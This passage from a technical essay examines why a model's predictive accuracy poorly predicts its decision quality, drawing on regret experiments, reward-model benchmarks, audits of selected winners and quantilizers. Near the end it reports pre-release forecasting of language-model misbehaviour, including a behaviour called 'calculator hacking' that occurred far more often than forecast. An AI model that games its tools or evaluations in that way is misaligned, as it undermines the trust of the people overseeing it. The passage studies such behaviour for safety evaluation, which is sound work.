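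Min and colleagues tested four models on four tasks, with 300 candidate movements from each of 256 starting positions per task. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the error common to all candidates was larger than the error in the differences between them. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the common error, even though it left more prediction error. These corrections used the true results, so they can help diagnose the problem but can't be used to fix it in practice. In a separate test with another model, correcting the common error worked better on two tasks.

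A further experiment removed a safeguard that stops the model from representing different scenes in almost the same way. Prediction error fell about 10,000-fold, because near-identical representations are easy to predict, but the success rate fell on every task. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a similar model and found that, when the goal was far away, planning with the two most accurate versions worked less well than taking random actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

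A model can also be accurate overall but unreliable near the point where the decision changes. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) examines models that predict whether a crystal is stable, which depends on whether its energy is above a threshold. Errors that are small relative to the full range of energies can still cause many unstable crystals to be classified as stable if their energies are close to the threshold. Riebesell and colleagues recommend testing such models on crystals generated by the search procedure researchers intend to use.

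Reward models raise the same difficulty. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports on a group of eight reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Language models trained with them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best one. Differences this small could be noise, but within this group a higher benchmark score clearly did not lead to a better language model. A likely reason, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) discusses, is that a benchmark's answers can differ from those the language model writes during training. *CriticHack* (2026) found that a robot reward model can perform well on average but poorly on the cases that optimisation makes more common.

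### 432 models on problems with known answers

To measure how well accuracy predicts regret, we need to know the true value of every candidate. Ma and Zhao used three tasks where these values were known. One was to choose among 1,152 settings for a program that builds decision trees, another among 576 settings for a program that classifies medical data, and the third among 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network. For every candidate, someone had already trained the program or network and recorded how well it performed.

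Ma and Zhao then fitted 432 models to predict performance from a small sample of these results, using six kinds of model, three sample sizes and four random seeds. They trained half the models on a random sample and the rest only on candidates with below-median performance, as happens when designers are looking for something better than anything on record. They then used each model to choose candidates from random pools of 100 and calculated its average regret, which is how far its choices fell short of the best candidate in each pool.

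They compared three ways of predicting that regret. One was R². Another drew random pairs of candidates and counted how often the model put a clearly worse candidate first. The last imitated the selection itself. In each round, the model picked a winner from a pool, the tester drew one more candidate at random, and the test recorded whether the newcomer was better than the winner by more than a set tolerance. The table gives the strength of each measure's rank correlation with regret:

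| Task and training sample | R² | Random pairs | Winner against newcomer, many rounds | Winner against newcomer, 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree settings, random | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Tree settings, worse half | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Classifier settings, random | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Classifier settings, worse half | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Network designs, random | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
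| Network designs, worse half | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The near-perfect figures for many rounds are unsurprising, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, because that test repeatedly samples the process whose regret it is meant to predict. The last column is better evidence, since 120 rounds need only 240 measurements. R² was a fair guide on the tree settings but a poor one on the network designs, where its lowest correlation has a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.54. A user could not have told from R² alone which kind of task they had.

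### Two similar models with opposite results

Checking random candidates can be equally misleading. Ma and Zhao used the same ridge regression procedure to fit two models to the classifier settings. The first overvalued 24.7% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, and the second 25.2%. When each model chose from pools of 1,000 candidates, the first never overvalued its winner by that much and the second always did. The first model's large errors were on candidates it did not choose.

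Some models failed less often as the pool of candidates grew, even though inflation from independent errors increases with pool size. Random forests (models made of many decision trees) and nearest-neighbour models overvalued up to a third of random candidates, yet their failure rate fell almost to zero in pools of 1,000. These models predict averages of recorded results. A plausible explanation is that averaging pulls all predictions towards the middle, so that poor candidates are overvalued and good ones undervalued, but the poor ones still rarely rank first.

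Ma and Zhao looked for warning signs that would need no new measurements. On the tree settings, a dangerous ridge model's highest prediction was usually far above every result in its training data, and this sign worked almost perfectly. The seller's forecast of $5,500 fits this pattern. But the same sign was no better than chance for boosted decision tree models, only seven of which were dangerous.

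### Predictions may propose, but measurements must certify

Ma and Zhao conclude that a search may use predictions freely to decide what to try next, but should use only measurements to rule out a candidate, decide to stop or report a value. If the search follows this rule and its confidence intervals are valid, its certified conclusions are correct with the chosen probability however bad the model is, although a bad model wastes measurements.

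Treating predictions as measurements can lead a program to certify the worse option. Suppose product A is worth nothing and product B is worth $100, but a model predicts the reverse. Without selling either product, a program repeatedly records the two predictions as if they were sales results. The recorded average for A stays at $100, and the confidence interval around it shrinks with each repetition, until the program certifies A as the better product.

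One search over the tree settings chose a setting using a model trained on the worse-performing half, without verifying the choice. The model predicted a score of 0.43, but the setting scored 0.34, a gap equal to 22% of the range of possible scores. Another search used a similarly biased model only to propose settings, and always recommended the best setting it had measured, so the scores it reported were measured rather than predicted. Its average regret was still worse than that of random search for most of its 340 measurements. With a model trained on representative data, the search reached a target quality in 94 measurements, compared with 204 for random search.

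The rule allows some use of predictions in certification, since an analyst can calibrate them against measurements and widen the intervals to match.

Measurements can also be wrong. In 2023, researchers reported that an autonomous laboratory, guided by predictions of stability, had made dozens of new compounds. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, records later concerns about whether the diffraction data had clearly identified the compounds and whether they were new.

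### Auditing the winners

Measuring every action before using it may cost too much, so Ma and Zhao also propose an audit of the selection procedure. In one version, the auditor draws 120 pools of 100 candidates, uses the model to choose a winner from each, measures the 120 winners and takes the 12th lowest result as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will be worth less than this floor. If more than 20% of winners fell below it, we would expect about 24 or more of the 120 to do so, but only 11 did.

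This guarantee needs no assumption about the model's accuracy, but a poor model gets a low floor. Ma and Zhao compared the audit with a conformal bound calibrated on 120 random candidates. The conformal bound failed for up to 99% of winners, while the audit's floor failed for at most 15%.

Auditing winners also takes far fewer measurements than auditing random candidates. Suppose a decision-maker wants to be 95% confident that the model badly overvalues at most 1% of winners from pools of 100. The Nμ(B) bound guarantees this only if no more than one candidate in 10,000 is badly overvalued. Establishing that from random candidates would take about 30,000 measurements with no failures. Measuring about 300 winners with no failures gives the same assurance directly.

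The cost depends heavily on what the decision-maker wants to certify:

- **A design in the top 1%.** Random search needs about 100 measurements to find a good network design. With a model screening pools of 100, it took about four, plus 320 for training and auditing the model. Over a campaign to find 100 designs, the total was about a fourteenth of the cost of random search.
- **A winner close to the best in its pool.** To be 95% confident that this fails at most 10% of the time in pools of 100, the newcomer test needs at least 5,990 measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can be fundamentally cheaper, because it has to rule out rare, excellent candidates that the model undervalues.
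- **The best item on a fixed list.** Certifying a tree setting to within 5% of the range took an average of 480,555 noisy measurements. If the items share no structure, predictions can't reduce this cost, because each item needs its own evidence.

### Why an audit lapses

An audit's results apply only to the fitted model and the source of candidates it tested. Retraining can produce a model with the same accuracy but different errors at the top of its ranking, as the two ridge models show. Adding a new source of candidates can be just as serious. If it supplies 3% of candidates, a pool of 100 will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, and in the worst case that candidate will be chosen.

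In Ma and Zhao's experiments, the damage was more gradual. They added weak network designs to the candidates and kept using the old floors. The share of winners that fell below a floor first exceeded 20% when the change affected about a fifth of the distribution. A decision-maker usually can't measure how far the candidates have changed, so Ma and Zhao advise repeating the audit after any change. All 48 repeated audits gave valid floors for the new candidates.

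They also changed the goal from accuracy on one set of images to accuracy on two others. The old floors no longer applied, because they referred to the first set, but all 24 new audits held. Each new audit took 120 measurements, the same as the original. Renewing an audit requires measurements, because relying on the model's own predictions would repeat the mistake of the program that certified product A.

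### Decisions that nobody can rehearse

These experiments come from tuning and designing machine-learning models, where a bad choice does little harm and the true values were already in a table. Auditing a treatment rule the same way would require giving 120 selected treatments to patients. The guarantees cover single choices, or a choice among complete policies that someone can run repeatedly, but certifying each step by which a robot improves its policy remains an open problem.

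When a trial would be too dangerous, an analyst may be able to apply inverse propensity weighting to past records instead. Li found that, under the most concentrated past practice tested, plain propensity weighting failed in 8% of settings when past practice favoured much the same actions as the new rule, and in 32% when it did not. For a one-off decision, such as whether to build a dam, an analyst can't run repeated trials and has few comparable records.

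An audit can also miss rare disasters. If an audit of 120 winners finds no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. If one winner in 10,000 causes a disaster, an audit of 120 has only about a 1% chance of including one. An auditor who measures only sales will also miss the customers that a pushy sales script drives away.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale how far such trials can be trusted for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they gave an unreleased model the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had it write the next reply, and used the replies to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time.

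The size of the rates was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. New kinds of misbehaviour rarer than about three in 100,000 were below the study's detection threshold, and Williams and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for rare dangers.

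In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast harmful replies across more queries than they tested. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful reply, and observe how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add queries. Extending the trend gave useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method depends on the trend continuing, so it isn't reliable for a danger that arises in an entirely different way.

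### What each view would accept as decisive

An advocate of correcting the estimates would compare the corrected estimates for winners with their measured values. The differences should average zero, even among the winners with the highest estimates. Globus-Harris and colleagues enforce a condition of this kind when several models each recommend an action and the decision-maker follows the one with the highest claimed payoff:

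E[claimed payoff − actual payoff | model i has the highest claimed payoff] = 0, for every model i

The procedure finds groups of cases in which the predictions are wrong on average, shifts the predictions to remove that error, and repeats until no group has a large average error. Choices based on the corrected predictions could still have high regret.

The decisive test of choosing among sampled candidates is to compare it with an unrestricted search, a comparison the study of the negotiating agent did not include. The choices made from sampled candidates should be feasible more often and worth more on average. If the unrestricted choices were worth more despite falling further short of their predicted value, the restriction would lose more value than it saved.

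Someone who favours pessimism would check whether the chosen candidates are worth at least their low estimates, and more than the candidates chosen by average predictions. Both checks have to use the particular model that will make the decisions. Ma and Zhao trained two deliberately cautious models in the same way on the classifier settings. One overvalued 9.0% of random candidates by more than the tolerance and chose safely. The other overvalued 11.6%, and its chosen candidates fell short by more than the tolerance in 30% of selections from pools of 100.

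People who favour stopping short of the maximum need to measure outcomes, including harms that the score leaves out, at several strengths of selection, such as the top 10%, the top 1% and the very top of the ranking. A fall in true value near the top would support their view, but a steady rise might not change their minds, because a stronger search could still find an error that the measurements missed. The guarantee they rely on depends on how often the base distribution causes harm, which can be very hard to establish. To promise at most one disaster in 1,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer needs a base distribution that causes at most one in 100,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 ordinary decisions without a disaster.
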